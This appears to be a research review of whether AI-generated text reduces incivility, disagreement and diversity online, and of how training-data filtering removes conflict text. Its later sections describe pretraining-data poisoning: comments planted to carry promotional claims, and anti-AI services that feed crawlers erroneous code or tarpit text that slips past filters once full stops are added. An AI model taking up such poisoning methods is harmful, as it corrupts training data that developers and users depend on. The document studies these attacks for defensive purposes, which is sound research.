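In the GPT-5.2 experiment, by contrast, toxicity stayed low even though personas also came with sample comments. That experiment used a newer model, milder subjects and five samples from several users, while Nudo and colleagues used 30 tweets from one politically active person. Any of these differences could explain the different results.

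Agents have also produced toxic text over long periods without imitating anyone in particular. In *An Empirical Study of Collective Behaviors and Social Dynamics*, Hashemi and Macy (2026) analysed 7 million posts from April 2023 to May 2024 by 32,000 agents on Chirper.ai, an X-like network without human users. They found that 31% of the agents had written at least one toxic post.

That figure partly reflects how much the agents posted, which was about 220 times each on average. If every agent had posted that often and each post had been equally likely to be toxic, a rate of one toxic post in 600 would have been enough for 31% of agents to post at least one. The true rate may be higher, because some agents were much more toxic than others. Humans were a favourite target, and the main hashtag was #killallhumans. When the researchers prompted agents to consider a post's possible harm first,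 the agents were 43% less willing to share their old toxic posts again.

There is therefore strong evidence that models are more civil than people, but it applies only to ordinary prompts. A shop owner's request for a product description doesn't call for rudeness. Someone who runs fake political accounts, however, may give a model hundreds of angry tweets to imitate, and the output could be ruder than the people who wrote them. Whether synthetic text lowers the web's incivility depends on how much of it comes from each kind of use. The audits of the web suggest that commercial pages are far more common, though they barely cover the platforms where fake accounts operate.

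### Disagreement among agents

When nobody asks them to object, models on the agent network Moltbook seldom quarrel. In *The Rise of AI Agent Communities*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) examined 122,438 posts from the network's first days. Of the posts they classified for tone, 65% were neutral, 25% positive and 10% negative. Only 1.6% expressed anger and 0.3% disgust.

Ben chaabane, Herath and Shrestha (2026), in *Comparing Sentiment Contagion in AI-Agent and Human Social Networks*, studied almost 2.9 million Moltbook posts and 1.5 million comments. They found that negative posts drew many more replies than neutral or positive ones, but most of those replies were neutral, and negative sentiment hardly spread from one day to the next. The agents mostly calmed an exchange down without praising or affirming the negative post.

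*MoltNet* (2026) measured conflict more directly by labelling whether each post and comment contained it. Conflict was rare. Most comments that contained it received no reply, and the replies they did receive were usually neutral. However, threads were considerably more likely to contain conflict later if it appeared in the opening post or an early comment. Agents seem to pick up conflict from one another to some extent, even if they rarely escalate it as people do.

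*The Moltbook Files* (2026) suggests that Moltbook is calm because no agent there has "a genuine belief to defend" or a concept of its own reputation. People who argue online often have both, and may keep going because they would lose something by backing down. The paper also found that emotional tone hardly varied between very different Moltbook communities, whereas on human platforms the topic usually predicts the tone. It warns that text collected from the web often includes social media posts whose origin nobody has checked, so conversations like these could end up in training data.

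Positive or neutral sentiment doesn't rule out disagreement here, just as it doesn't in Dolezal and colleagues' cheerful web pages. "Your proof fails at the third step" disagrees in a neutral tone. In Li and colleagues' results, posts about security threats were the most neutral of any theme, at 76%, yet they warned of malicious files and stolen passwords.

Agents can take opposing sides. On Chirper, Hashemi and Macy scored each agent by how favourably it wrote about humans, and the scores formed two clusters near opposite ends of the scale. They also identified about 43,000 liberal posts and 17,000 conservative ones. But a network can contain opposing opinions without much argument if agents state their views and don't dispute each other's.

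The evidence that synthetic text contains less disagreement is much weaker than the evidence that it contains less incivility. Lin and colleagues' models challenged offensive comments about as often as people did, although the models had instructions to do so. Moltbook's agents had more freedom and rarely fought, but the studies of Moltbook measured tone and open conflict, so they would have missed many polite objections. None of these researchers counted how often people and models dispute the same posts without being told to.

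### The range of claims and ideas

Text can also lose variety without any change in how often writers disagree. If every critic of a policy makes the same objection, the other objections disappear. In the GPT-5.2 experiment, average similarity between comments was 0.541 without personas and 0.225 in the human threads. Length explains little of this gap, since the comments with personas were about as long as the human ones and still scored 0.458. Comments on Moltbook, where agents run on several models, scored 0.321, although the agents' freer choice of subjects may also have lowered the score. Synthetic text on the web comes from many sources too, so a single model's output probably overstates how uniform that text is.

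*What and Whose Knowledge?* (Wright, Masud and colleagues, 2025) measured the range of information in AI-generated text by counting claims instead of comparing whole texts. The researchers asked 27 models about 155 topics, including nuclear weapons, free speech and the Berlin Wall, using 200 differently worded prompts for each. Another model split the 1.7 million responses into 70 million separate claims. The researchers then grouped claims that implied each other, so that two wordings of the same fact counted as one. For comparison, they processed up to 40 pages from a Google search on each topic in the same way.

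If *pᵢ* is the share of claims in group *i*, the diversity score is

*D* = exp(−Σ *pᵢ* ln *pᵢ*).

A model that made 1,000 different claims equally often would score 1,000. If it mostly repeated a few of them, it would score much lower, even if the others still appeared occasionally. Because bigger samples contain more rare claims, the team also trimmed the models' samples until each covered about the same proportion of what that model might say.

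Every model scored below web search for diversity. Search averaged 3,110, while GPT-5, the most diverse model, averaged 2,621, about 16% lower. (The University of Copenhagen's *AI chatbots give us a narrow slice of knowledge* (2026) puts GPT-5's shortfall at 18.7%, but that is how much higher search scored than GPT-5.) Most models did far worse. Without access to search results, the average model scored about 940, less than a third of the search average. Giving models relevant web pages added about 660 points, which suggests that much of their variety depends on the variety of the web.

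More encouragingly, diversity generally rose between late 2022 and 2025 in three of the four model families, with especially large gains for GPT-5 and Google's Gemma 3. Larger models were less diverse than smaller ones, perhaps because they memorise more and so repeat the same facts. However, these scores don't measure disagreement. Two claims about the Berlin Wall, one giving its length and the other the date it fell, count as different even though nobody would argue over them.

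To examine which ideas disappear, Peter and colleagues asked base and post-trained versions of eight model families for solutions to climate change. They used 64 versions of the question, collected 50 answers to each, and sorted the answers into 48 topics. Post-training made answers less varied, and large post-trained models gave less varied answers than small ones.

Mentions of renewable energy increased the most, with odds about 45 times higher for large post-trained models than for small base models. Social and political approaches, alternative economic systems and nuclear power were all mentioned less often, although newer commercial models mentioned nuclear power much more often. The results were similar for questions about poverty and homelessness, where post-trained models were more likely to suggest retraining and universal basic income, and less likely to suggest reforming pensions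 or the rules for landlords.

The wording of the questions contributed to some of this narrowing. Many asked for the "best" or "most promising" solution, sometimes in a single sentence, and a sensible answer to that is often the conventional one. Asking models to brainstorm first brought back some of the missing topics. Still, several of the topics that became less common challenge existing political or economic arrangements, as much dissent does. A model's output could therefore lose certain kinds of dissent without any change in tone.

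The evidence for a narrower range is strong for single models but weaker for synthetic text as a whole, which mixes many models, prompts and human edits. People exposed to uniform model text also don't always write more alike. Chakraborty and colleagues also had 221 students discuss Thanksgiving in nine online threads, some of which included AI agents. The students' posts were less alike in the threads with agents (average similarity 0.30 or 0.31) than in those without (0.40). The agents may have introduced subjects that the students then took up. But each condition had only three threads, and Thanksgiving memories give people little to disagree about.

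## Whether online discussion has become more alike

Each model draws on a narrower range of claims than people do, but online discussion as a whole may not have narrowed. A forum has many human writers, and those who use a chatbot may edit its text or ask it for different things. Researchers have therefore tracked how similar texts were to each other before and after ChatGPT's release. They usually measure average semantic similarity, which can change for reasons unrelated to people's opinions.

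### Measuring how alike texts are

An encoder, the program that produces embeddings, in effect gives each text an arrow in a space with hundreds of dimensions, which researchers scale to length 1. For *n* texts with arrows *x₁* to *xₙ*, the average cosine is

*H* = Σ (*xᵢ* · *xⱼ*) / (*n*(*n* − 1)),

where the sum covers every ordered pair of different texts. They usually compute *H* for each month and look for a trend.

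Suppose three comments have the two-dimensional arrows (1, 0), (0.8, 0.6) and (0, 1). The cosines are 0.8, 0.6 and 0, so *H* is 0.47. If the third comment had the same arrow as the second, the cosines would be 0.8, 0.8 and 1, and *H* would be 0.87.

Real embeddings are harder to interpret because many encoders give all texts a large shared component. In the original example, adding a third coordinate of 2 to every arrow and rescaling raises *H* from 0.47 to 0.89, and a third coordinate of 3 raises it to 0.95. The comments differ in the same ways as before, but those differences now make up a smaller part of each arrow. If the shared component grows over time, people will seem to be growing more alike.

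Longer texts can have a larger shared part. Many encoders produce a list of numbers for each token and then average the lists, which cancels much of what is peculiar to each text and leaves what most texts have in common. *Pooling and Semantic Shift* (2026) argues that the cause is this averaging combined with changes of subject within a long text, more than length itself. The effect also depends on the encoder. *An Automated Length-Aware Quality Metric for Summarization* (2025) examined 4,410 examples and found that any link between length and embedding was too weak to change the cosines much.

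### A Reddit finding and its re-analysis

In *Asymmetric Discourse Homogenization and Shared Language Technology*, Liu (2026) analysed 6.06 million comments posted between 2019 and 2025 in two Reddit forums, r/AskConservatives and r/AskALiberal. Users there label their own politics. Liu measured monthly similarity within each political group using DeBERTa, an encoder whose developers had not trained it to compare texts, and fitted the equation

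*H* = *α* + *βt* + *γP* + *δtP*,

where *t* is time in months and *P* is 0 before ChatGPT's release and 1 afterwards. The coefficient *γ* measures any sudden jump relative to the earlier trend.

The paper, dated August 2026, reported a jump in similarity of 0.0081 among conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives (p < 0.001) and none among liberals' comments in r/AskALiberal. The similarity of the conservatives' comments had been falling by about 0.0005 a month and fell more slowly after 2022, so they hadn't become more alike in absolute terms. Liu described this as an interrupted trend towards diversity and suggested that AI had narrowed the forum's shared habits of argument.

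The finding held under several statistical designs and with daily, weekly or monthly data. But when Liu tested 2,377 possible dates for the supposed break, about half produced a larger jump than ChatGPT's release date did. The effect also disappeared among users who had posted both before and after the release. Liu took both results as signs of a gradual, community-wide change.

Liu later re-examined the finding with Mingyu Shu. *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* (Liu and Shu, 2026) attributes it to comment length. Conservatives' comments in r/AskConservatives shrank from an average of 109 words in 2019 to 61 in 2022, then stayed at about that length. DeBERTa gives shorter comments lower similarity scores, so measured similarity fell and then levelled off. A straight line fitted to the early years keeps falling after 2022, and the gap between that line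 and the flat data looks like a jump.

To isolate the effect of length, Liu and Shu took 20,000 comments of at least 150 words and cut each one to its first 10, 20, 40, 80 or 150 words. Each comment's author and subject stayed the same, but average similarity under DeBERTa rose from 0.904 at 10 words to 0.968 at 150. That increase is eight times the jump in the original study. Similarity rose even more under BGE, an encoder trained to compare texts, from 0.452 to 0.612. Under mpnet, another such encoder, it stayed between 0.125 and 0.151 with no steady trend.

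They then ran a placebo test 50 times, each time replacing every comment with a random one of similar length from any group and any month. This kept the original pattern of lengths but removed everything else, including politics and date. In their sample, the conservatives' jump exceeded the liberals' by 0.0089. The placebo tests produced an average difference of 0.0072, or 81% of the original difference. A simulation that drew all its text from one fixed pool of comments and varied only the lengths reproduced 78% of it.

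### What remains after the correction

Liu and Shu corrected for length by sorting comments into five length bands, measuring similarity within each band, and averaging the results. Under DeBERTa, the difference between the camps fell from 3.96 to 1.09 standard deviations of the monthly figures (p = 0.26). The corrected difference was 0.44 under BGE and 0.08 under mpnet, both far from significant. With mpnet and all 6.06 million comments, it was 0.00.

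These results don't rule out a moderate effect. The p-value for the corrected DeBERTa estimate implies a range from about −0.8 to 3.0 standard deviations, which excludes a difference as large as the original one.

The correction also addresses the difference between the camps more directly than any change they shared. When Liu and Shu fitted trends to 2021 and 2022 alone, the corrected similarity of all four groups (each camp in each forum) later drifted 2.1 to 3.2 standard deviations above the trend, with the smallest drift among conservatives in r/AskConservatives. That could be a general convergence, but projecting a two-year trend over the next three years is risky. Their main statistical test also had a false-positive rate of 10% to 15% on simulated data sets with no jump, instead of the intended 5%.

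Liberal and conservative comments became more alike before ChatGPT was released. Liu and Shu measured the squared distance between the average liberal comment and the average conservative comment, again within length bands. From 2019 to 2022, it fell from 0.0145 to 0.0018 in r/AskConservatives and from 0.0080 to 0.0025 in r/AskALiberal. It then stayed flat in r/AskConservatives and rose slightly in r/AskALiberal. The two camps also became harder to tell apart with a classifier. In r/AskConservatives, the chance that it ranked a random pair of comments correctly fell from 69% to 57%; guessing would give 50%.

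The placebo produced distances below 0.001 in every year, so length doesn't explain this convergence. ChatGPT doesn't explain it either, because it arrived only at the end of the convergence. It's impossible to tell from the data whether established users changed or newcomers replaced them. Either way, a large convergence can happen without chatbots, so timing alone wouldn't be enough to link a similar one after 2022 to AI.

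### The same error on Stack Exchange

Length can also create a false result in the other direction. Liu and Shu repeated the analysis on 575,000 answers posted from January 2018 to March 2024 on eight sites in Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer forums. On the two largest technical sites, Super User and Unix & Linux, similarity measured with DeBERTa rose by about 1.6 standard deviations after ChatGPT's release (p < 0.001), as one would expect if programmers had begun pasting in chatbot answers.

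Answers had also grown longer, however, from 103 to 109 words on Super User and from 95 to 110 on Unix & Linux. The length-only placebo jumped by 1.90 and 2.09 standard deviations, more than the real data did. Once the analysis accounted for length, no encoder showed that the technical sites had become more alike. Longer answers had produced the false result on Stack Exchange, just as comments that stopped shrinking had on Reddit.

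Liu and Shu then reviewed 31 studies that measure homogenization with embeddings. Twelve compared different periods, and Liu and Shu rated six of these at medium or higher risk of the same error. They could not confirm that any of the 12 had adjusted its similarity scores for length. The ratings are their judgement of each method, and a study rated at risk may still be correct.

### A randomized experiment that survives

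Randomized experiments are much safer, because the groups should differ only in the treatment. In *Generative AI enhances individual creativity but reduces the collective diversity*, Doshi and Hauser (2024) had 293 people write an eight-sentence story about an adventure at sea, in a jungle or on another planet. They randomly allowed each writer to request no ideas, one idea or up to five ideas from GPT-4, each three sentences long. Almost nine in ten writers who could request an idea did.

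A separate group of 600 readers rated the stories from both AI groups as more novel, on average, than the unaided ones. But the AI-assisted stories were more alike. On a scale from 0 to 100, each story's similarity to the rest of its group was 0.87 points higher with one idea from GPT-4 and 0.72 points higher with five. Those differences are 10.7% and 8.9% of the range of scores among unaided stories. The AI-assisted stories were also closer to GPT-4's ideas, which suggests writers had built on them.

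Liu and Shu re-encoded the stories with their three encoders and found the effect of one AI idea under all of them, even DeBERTa. The AI-assisted stories were 10% to 17% longer despite the fixed number of sentences, so length could have contributed to the effect. With length controlled, the DeBERTa estimate was still in the same direction, at 0.21 standard deviations, but the evidence was weaker (p = 0.06).

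Similarity scores can suggest a convergence that did not happen if the shared component is left in, but a careless correction can also hide a real one. Researchers often subtract the average embedding from every text's embedding and then rescale the result to length 1. The AI-assisted stories were close to the average, so little remained after the subtraction, and rescaling exaggerated the minor differences among them. They came out less alike than the human stories under every encoder. When Liu and Shu measured distances without rescaling, the original effect returned.

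The experiment shows that AI help can make a set of texts more alike, but the help it tested was unusually uniform. Every writer with the same topic drew on ideas from the same model and prompt, and nobody could ask for something different. Forum users, by contrast, choose their own subjects, models and prompts.

### Shared wording and shared ideas

Texts can also become more alike in wording while their ideas stay varied. Burtch (2026), in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Monoculture*, separated wording from ideas by studying computer code, where the same method can appear under many different variable names. The study covers 61,565 programs submitted to 285 contests on Kaggle, where people compete to build the best prediction model.

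Programmers often set a "seed", an arbitrary number that makes random steps repeatable, and many choose 42, a joke from Douglas Adams's novel *The Hitchhiker's Guide to the Galaxy*. Among programs with a seed, the share using 42 rose from a little over two-fifths when ChatGPT appeared to 91.9% by May 2026.

Burtch compared whole programs with two measures, one based on the exact words in the code and the other on an encoder trained to find code that does a similar job. In a test on 25 made-up programs, two that used the same method with different names were 0.75 apart on the first measure and 0.03 apart on the second. After ChatGPT's release, programs within a contest grew more alike in wording (p = 0.005) but not significantly more alike in method (p = 0.28).

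The pairwise comparison alone can't rule out convergence in method. Its margin of error includes a monthly change as large as the one in wording, and it used the subtract-and-stretch step that reversed the story result. Burtch also calculated, without stretching the embeddings, how many independent directions the programs in each contest varied along. That number fell clearly for wording but did not change significantly for method. Neither calculation adjusted for program length. Contests with more AI-like comments in their code also had somewhat more similar methods (p = 0.028), though the link was about half as strong as the one for wording. Methods may therefore still have become somewhat more alike.

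Burtch suggests that people let the model make the choices they don't care about, such as variable names, and keep control of the rest. This could explain why the story writers' ideas converged, since GPT-4 supplied those ideas. By the same reasoning, someone who asks a chatbot to polish an objection would probably keep the objection, while someone who asks it for an opinion might get the same one as everyone else. Kaggle also rewards contestants for finding something their rivals missed, and the owner of a routine commercial website doesn't have that incentive.

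### When everyone is discussing the same news

A forum's comments also become more alike when everyone discusses the same event. Liu and Shu call this a shared agenda and distinguish it from a shared voice, where people write about a subject in the same way. They treated the direction in which each week's comments clustered most strongly as that week's dominant topic. The strength of this topic explained 78% of the weekly variation in similarity in r/AskALiberal and 44% in r/AskConservatives.

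They also examined 30 political events from 2019 to 2025, including impeachments and elections. Similarity rose in both camps and both forums in the week of an event and the week after, and the rise was gone by the sixth week. When they removed the dominant topic, similarity didn't rise. Comments within the same thread didn't become more alike either, so the rise came from people discussing the same topic, not from discussing it in more similar ways.

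The largest spike in r/AskALiberal came in the week of 7 October 2023, when Hamas attacked Israel, and the next largest came during the 2024 election campaign. Both came after ChatGPT's release, so in a simple before-and-after comparison, the effect of busy news years could look like an effect of AI. Removing a single dominant direction is a crude way to separate subject from style, and Liu and Shu present it as a demonstration of the problem rather than a solution.

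### What this means for the web as a whole

Dolezal and colleagues also used a monthly series to find that new web pages have grown more alike. They don't report controlling for length, so the same error could affect their finding, though it may still be correct.

Two features of the study make a large error less likely. Random pages score close to 0 with its sentence encoder, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, so its embeddings don't have a shared component as large as DeBERTa's. The study's minimum paragraph length also removed the shortest texts.

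However, the effect is also small, with synthetic pages scoring 0.0175 higher than other pages. On Reddit, the average from mpnet, the steadiest of the three encoders, varied by 0.026 when only comment length changed. A length-only placebo could show how much of the trend is real, using embeddings the team has already computed.

Like shared news, a change in the mix of pages, such as more shops and fewer personal blogs, could raise the average similarity without making any shop or blog less distinctive. The result is best read as moderate evidence that new pages are more alike, but it does not establish the cause.

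### Why similarity does not count disagreement

Even a perfectly corrected similarity score would reveal little about how much people argue. *Measuring Belief Dynamics on Twitter* (2022) reports that mpnet gives "climate change is real" and "climate change is not real", which share a subject and nearly all their words, a similarity of 0.9. *Embedding Models for Stance-Aware Argument Retrieval* (2026) describes the same difficulty in search. When someone looks for arguments on one side of a claim, the hardest ones to screen out are those on the other side.

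Posts in a forum where everyone argues about one tax could therefore score as more alike than posts in a forum where everyone agrees about 20 different subjects. Removing the effect of the shared topic wouldn't fix this, because two people's writing styles can be similar or different whether or not they agree.

Liu and Shu compared 192,975 Reddit replies with the comments they answered, and with other comments of similar length from the same thread and camp. Replies to the other camp were more similar to the comments they answered than replies within a camp were. This was partly because people quoted opponents more often, in 19.5% of replies compared with about 14% within a camp, but a smaller difference remained without the quotations. Nobody labelled which replies disagreed, but the result is what one would expect if people who object to a comment address its specific points. In that case,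 more argument could make comments more alike.

The convergence of liberals and conservatives before 2022 could mean that they came to agree more, or that they started arguing about the same subjects in the same terms.

Counting disagreement requires a second step that identifies each writer's position. *BaIT* (2022), a system for judging the trustworthiness of news, first uses all-MiniLM-L6-v2 to find the sentences in an article most relevant to its headline, whether they support or contradict it. It then uses another encoder, trained to recognise when one sentence supports or contradicts another, to separate the supporting sentences from the contradicting ones. A similar method, applied to a forum's replies month by month, could show whether people dispute one another less than they did before ChatGPT. None of the homogenization studies described here identified writers' positions.

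## What data filtering removes before training

New web text affects a model only if it passes filtering, and most web text doesn't. Nguyen, Li and colleagues (2025) report in *Recycling the Web* that developers sometimes discard up to 99% of a crawl to get the best results. If filters remove arguments and insults more often than other text, the training data may contain few of them even if people still write many.

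Two hypothetical pages can illustrate the filters. The first is a local newspaper's report on a planned bus lane, with 80 readers quarrelling in the comments. The second is a chatbot's cheerful article about the benefits of buses. Developers order their filters differently, and few use every kind, but most of the tests below would apply to both pages.

### Comments and the pages around them

An extraction program first pulls the main text out of a page's code and discards menus, adverts and other clutter. It should nearly always keep the chatbot's article, but it may discard the comments. Graf, Hajishirzi and colleagues (2026), in *Pretraining Data Can Be Poisoned through Computational Propaganda*, measured how often comments survive to find out whether outsiders could plant text in training data. They scanned 181,857 pages from a December 2025 Common Crawl snapshot and found comment software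 on 3.4% of them. In saved copies of such pages, they replaced the comments with test text, then applied the extractor and filters used to build Olmo 3's corpus.

The extractor kept 71.9% of the test comments. At that rate, it would have more than a one-in-four chance of removing the bus-lane quarrel while keeping the news report above it.

Of the pages whose comments survived extraction, 28.8% passed general rules on length, symbols, repetition and blocked addresses. Of those, 40.4% passed the tests for English, and 47.1% of the remainder passed a quality classifier. Overall, 5.5% passed all three stages. The figure was 7.2% when the original comments were left in place, and the team found that swapping the comments had no significant effect on extraction or quality filtering. These filters judge whole documents, so whether a comment is kept depends mostly on the page around it. An insult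 below a well-written news report can enter a corpus even when a careful objection below a product listing is lost.

Pages with comments seem to pass filtering slightly less often than average. About 11.6% of them passed both the general rules and the tests for English, whereas similar rules kept 15.4% of all the documents in Olmo 3's crawls. The comparison is rough because the snapshots differ.

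Filtering by web address can remove whole communities from the training data. *Towards a Cleaner Document-Oriented Multilingual Crawled Corpus* (2022) describes UT1, a widely available blocklist that schools use to control internet access. Its adult section has about 3.7 million entries, including several social networks where some users post adult material. A developer who drops every listed site also loses the arguments people have on those networks.

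Language tests probably favour the chatbot's article too, because it uses standard English throughout. A quarrel may contain slang, misspellings and fragments that lower a language classifier's confidence score.

### Blocked words

The best-documented word filter belongs to C4, a widely used training corpus made from the April 2019 Common Crawl snapshot. C4's rules removed every line that lacked closing punctuation or had fewer than three words, so a reply like "You're wrong." would disappear. They also removed every page containing any word from a public list of obscenities and slurs, originally compiled to keep a search engine from suggesting those words.

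*Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) compared versions of C4 made with and without the word list. The list removed 30 million of 395 million pages, or about 8%, but 42 billion of 198 billion tokens, or 21%. The removed pages averaged about 1,400 tokens, more than three times the average for the pages that stayed.

Long pages are at greater risk because they have more chances to contain a listed word. If a fraction *q* of words is on the list and they occur independently, a page of *n* words survives with probability

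(1 − *q*)ⁿ.

If one word in every 2,000 were on the list, a 40-word comment on its own page would survive 98% of the time, but a 4,000-word thread only 14% of the time. Swearing comes in clusters, so real threads would survive somewhat more often. Still, one reader's obscenity is enough for the filter to remove the other 79 comments and the news report. The chatbot's article would almost certainly pass.

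Much of what the list removed was harmless. In a sample of 100,000 removed pages, only 31% belonged to groups of largely sexual content, and the other groups included pages about medicine, law and politics. The list removed 42% of pages in African American English and 32% in Hispanic-aligned English, compared with 6.2% in white-aligned English. Dodge and colleagues advised developers not to use such lists at all, noting that people can express hatred without any listed word and that some listed words are much less offensive when used by members of the group they refer to. The audit didn't count arguments or insults, but a filter that removes political pages presumably removes some political argument.

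### Current filters

Reflection's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) shows how one company now filters web text. Reflection started with 245 billion pages for Beam, its first openly available model, and cut them to 97 billion by removing exact copies. It then computed about 40 signals for each page. One signal is the number of blocked words, but a single obscenity no longer has to disqualify a page.

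Filters also use the share of words in capitals, the share of lines ending in an ellipsis, and the amount of repeated phrasing. All three are often high in heated threads, where people shout in capitals, trail off and quote each other. A filter based on any of them could remove a quarrel without measuring its tone.

The team sorted pages by subject and filtered each group separately.

| Web text | Trillion tokens before filtering | Trillion tokens after filtering | Share kept |
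|---|---|---|---|
| Maths | 0.86 | 0.30 | 35% |
| Code | 2.42 | 0.46 | 19% |
| Other science and technology | 6.91 | 2.29 | 33% |
| All other English | 100.82 | 6.69 | 6.6% |

The last row would include both of the bus pages. That group also contains most of the web's spam and advertising, so its low survival rate doesn't show that filters single out arguments. But Reflection separated the subjects because the field's standard rules would have removed 80% to 88% of the technical web text that it eventually kept. Generic rules can evidently discard most of a useful kind of text without anyone intending it. Reflection protected technical pages with their own filters but had no separate category for discussions.

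Reflection also filtered out material it considered not safe for work, a label that usually refers to sexual or graphic content. Some developers go further and remove text that a classifier scores as toxic, which probably removes some arguments too. *Anti-AI in the Wild* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026), a study of 25 Reddit communities, found that 30.0% of posts were toxic in communities devoted to supporting, opposing or debating AI, compared with 4.4% in general AI communities. A filter that removed every toxic post would therefore remove almost a third of the posts in the first group, including any real objections they contain, but very few in the second.

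### What counts as quality

Much of what remains after filtering depends on quality classifiers, which give higher scores to text that resembles their training examples of good writing. Nguyen and colleagues describe an influential classifier from a project called DCLM. Like Olmo 3's classifier, it learned to recognise good text from chatbot-style answers and a Reddit explainer forum. Both kinds of text explain something to a cooperative reader. The chatbot's article resembles them much more than the quarrel does, so it would probably score higher.

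Other classifiers might rank the pages differently. Reflection tested several on a small, deliberately difficult set of pages, including well-written ones on taboo subjects. The DCLM classifier ranked a good page above a bad one 65% of the time. Another popular classifier, trained to recognise educational pages, did so 52% of the time, hardly better than chance. Reflection's own classifier reached 91%. An angry but well-argued essay might therefore pass one company's filter and fail another's.

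Filters that favor chatbot-like writing would also increase the share of synthetic text. If 24% of a crawl were synthetic and synthetic pages were twice as likely as human ones to pass the filters, they would make up 39% of the curated corpus. If they were half as likely to pass, they would make up 14%. Developers could measure this effect by running a detector before and after filtering, but the web audits measured pages only before curation.

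Many pipelines remove near-duplicate pages, which favors human writing. This step alone cut Reflection's general English text by 53%. Chatbots may produce many similar articles about buses, while a quarrel among 80 people is unlikely to closely match another page.

*One Model Is Not a Crowd* tested this using human comments on about 7,500 YouTube videos from 2018 and 2019, and comments that 35 models wrote on the same videos. In some tests, one model wrote all the comments for a video. In others, up to about 15 models contributed, with or without instructions to cover different themes, such as a phone's battery or a running joke. The researchers combined the comments into documents of 256 to 512 tokens and applied filters modelled on pipelines from IBM and Nvidia. The filters removed duplicates, passages with very similar meanings, and text that was hard to read or unusually predictable or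 unpredictable.

Filtering kept human comments most often, along with comments that several models wrote on assigned themes. It removed more of the other model-written sets, which were less varied. A quality classifier then placed most of the model comments written without assigned themes in its middle tier, but spread human comments more widely across its tiers. All the sets scored low for educational value.

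These results suggest that filters don't always favor synthetic text. But the researchers removed toxic comments and excluded replies before the test, so the test data contained few real quarrels and the results don't show whether hostility affects survival. Synthetic web text comes from many models and prompts, so its survival rate may be closer to that of the mixed set than to that of one model's output.

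### Rewriting pages

A developer can have a model rewrite a weak page instead of discarding it. Nguyen and colleagues took pages that had passed simple filtering rules and prompted Meta's Llama 3.3 to work out what each page was for and then write a better version. They kept the top 10% of the rewrites, as ranked by a classifier trained on the same kinds of good examples as DCLM's classifier. About 82% of the rewrites they kept came from pages that the usual quality filter would have discarded.

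The team trained models on a mix of the rewrites and the best original pages. At the largest size tested, the mix raised the average score on 22 tasks by 2.5 percentage points compared with using the best original pages alone. The rewrites were less varied, with fewer distinct word pairs than the same amount of original text, but the higher scores still give developers a good reason to rewrite pages.

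Nguyen and colleagues didn't examine what happened to arguments. A model given the bus-lane page might write a balanced summary that kept the readers' objections but not their insults, or it might drop the comments completely. Graf and colleagues offer some evidence that opinions can survive. When a model rewrote pages containing planted claims in favour of one company or product, about two-thirds of the claims kept their meaning.

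Other researchers rewrite text specifically to remove hostility. Shao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Detoxification for LLM*, first trained a small model on hate speech. A larger model then rewrote each hateful passage. At every token, the method compared the two models' predictions and made the tokens that the hate-speech model particularly favoured less likely. The larger model produced several versions this way, and the method kept the one with the highest score,

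*λ*(1 − *t*) + (1 − *λ*)*s*,

where *t* is the version's toxicity, *s* is its semantic similarity to the original, and *λ* sets the balance between them. The main experiments used a *λ* of 0.5.

Suppose one version keeps the original's sarcasm and scores 0.40 for toxicity and 0.95 for similarity, for a total of 0.775. A flatter version that scores 0.02 for toxicity and 0.80 for similarity gets 0.89 and wins, even though it is further from what the writer meant.

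To test the method, Shao and colleagues prompted GPT-2 XL, an older model, with statements about social groups and collected 25 continuations of each. Training on the rewritten text cut the average chance that at least one continuation was toxic from 0.54 to 0.18, while the best earlier methods cut it only to 0.42. But the model's output became more repetitive, with about half as many distinct word pairs for its length.

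The researchers concede that rewriting can weaken "sarcasm, emotional intensity, and rhetorical expression". It could also weaken disagreement without this showing in the similarity score. In one test of their method, rewrites averaged 0.87 for similarity to the originals, but an encoder can rate a claim and its denial as nearly the same, so a high score isn't proof that a rewrite kept the original's objection. The researchers used a collection of hate speech, and rewriting ordinary arguments might lose less.

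Rewritten text isn't contamination, because the developer chose it. The developer still has the original pages and can train models with and without the rewrites to see what changes. A developer who unknowingly collects the chatbot's bus article can't make that comparison. But rewriting and contamination can affect tone in similar ways, and a company that rewrites billions of pages could remove more hostility from its own corpus than chatbot users remove from the web.

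### Adversarial text

Filters that catch insults can miss deception, because deceptive text is often well written. Some opponents of AI exploit this weakness. Poison Fountain, a service examined by Zhang and colleagues, feeds crawlers text and code with intentional errors. Two-thirds of its code samples contained invented facts, broken logic or misused commands, yet 93.6% passed a public filtering pipeline for code, compared with 95.0% of real code from GitHub.

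The researchers also tested crawler tarpits, programs that trap crawlers in an endless maze of generated pages. Only 16.4% of the tarpit text survived curation at first, but 91.9% survived once each paragraph ended with a full stop, even though this made the text no more truthful. Curation this sensitive to punctuation could also remove real comments, since many people don't end a quick reply with a full stop.

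Little of this material has reached training data so far. Zhang and colleagues found 564 distinct documents from such tools in Common Crawl, and one tarpit page in FineWeb, a public training corpus. Still, the result suggests that filtering changes the mix of conflict text as well as the amount, because word lists and toxicity scores screen for obscene replies but would let a polite lie through.

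### Text that crawlers never collect

Some arguments are missing because site owners increasingly block AI crawlers. Zhang and colleagues cite figures showing that over 28% of the most actively maintained and important sources in C4 became fully restricted between 2023 and 2024, and that more than a million customers of Cloudflare, a company that manages web traffic, had chosen to block AI crawlers by July 2025.

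Reddit began charging for large-scale access to its data in 2023 and signed licensing deals with Google and OpenAI in 2024. Companies with such deals can train on whole threads, while a university group that relies on Common Crawl may get few of them. Graf and colleagues' estimate that 3.4% of crawled pages have comments reflects these limits, because they could count only pages that Common Crawl had collected.

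When sites restrict crawler access, training data loses their pages regardless of tone or author. This could still reduce the share of conflict text if the sites that restrict access are often the ones where people argue. Large social platforms are both restricted and argumentative, but newspapers that block crawlers also remove a great deal of calm reporting.

### Filtering compared with contamination

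Filtering and limited access could plausibly remove more conflict text than contamination does, but nobody appears to have compared them. A simple calculation shows what a comparison would need to establish. Let *r* be conflict text's chance of surviving curation divided by the chance for other text. If conflict text makes up a share *h* of a crawl, its share after curation is

*rh* / (*rh* + 1 − *h*).

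Suppose again that *h* is 10%. If conflict text is half as likely as other text to survive filtering, its share falls to 5.3%. The 24% synthetic share of the August 2026 crawl would lower it from 10% to 7.6% at worst. Filtering alone would lower it that far if conflict text were about a quarter less likely to survive (*r* = 0.74).

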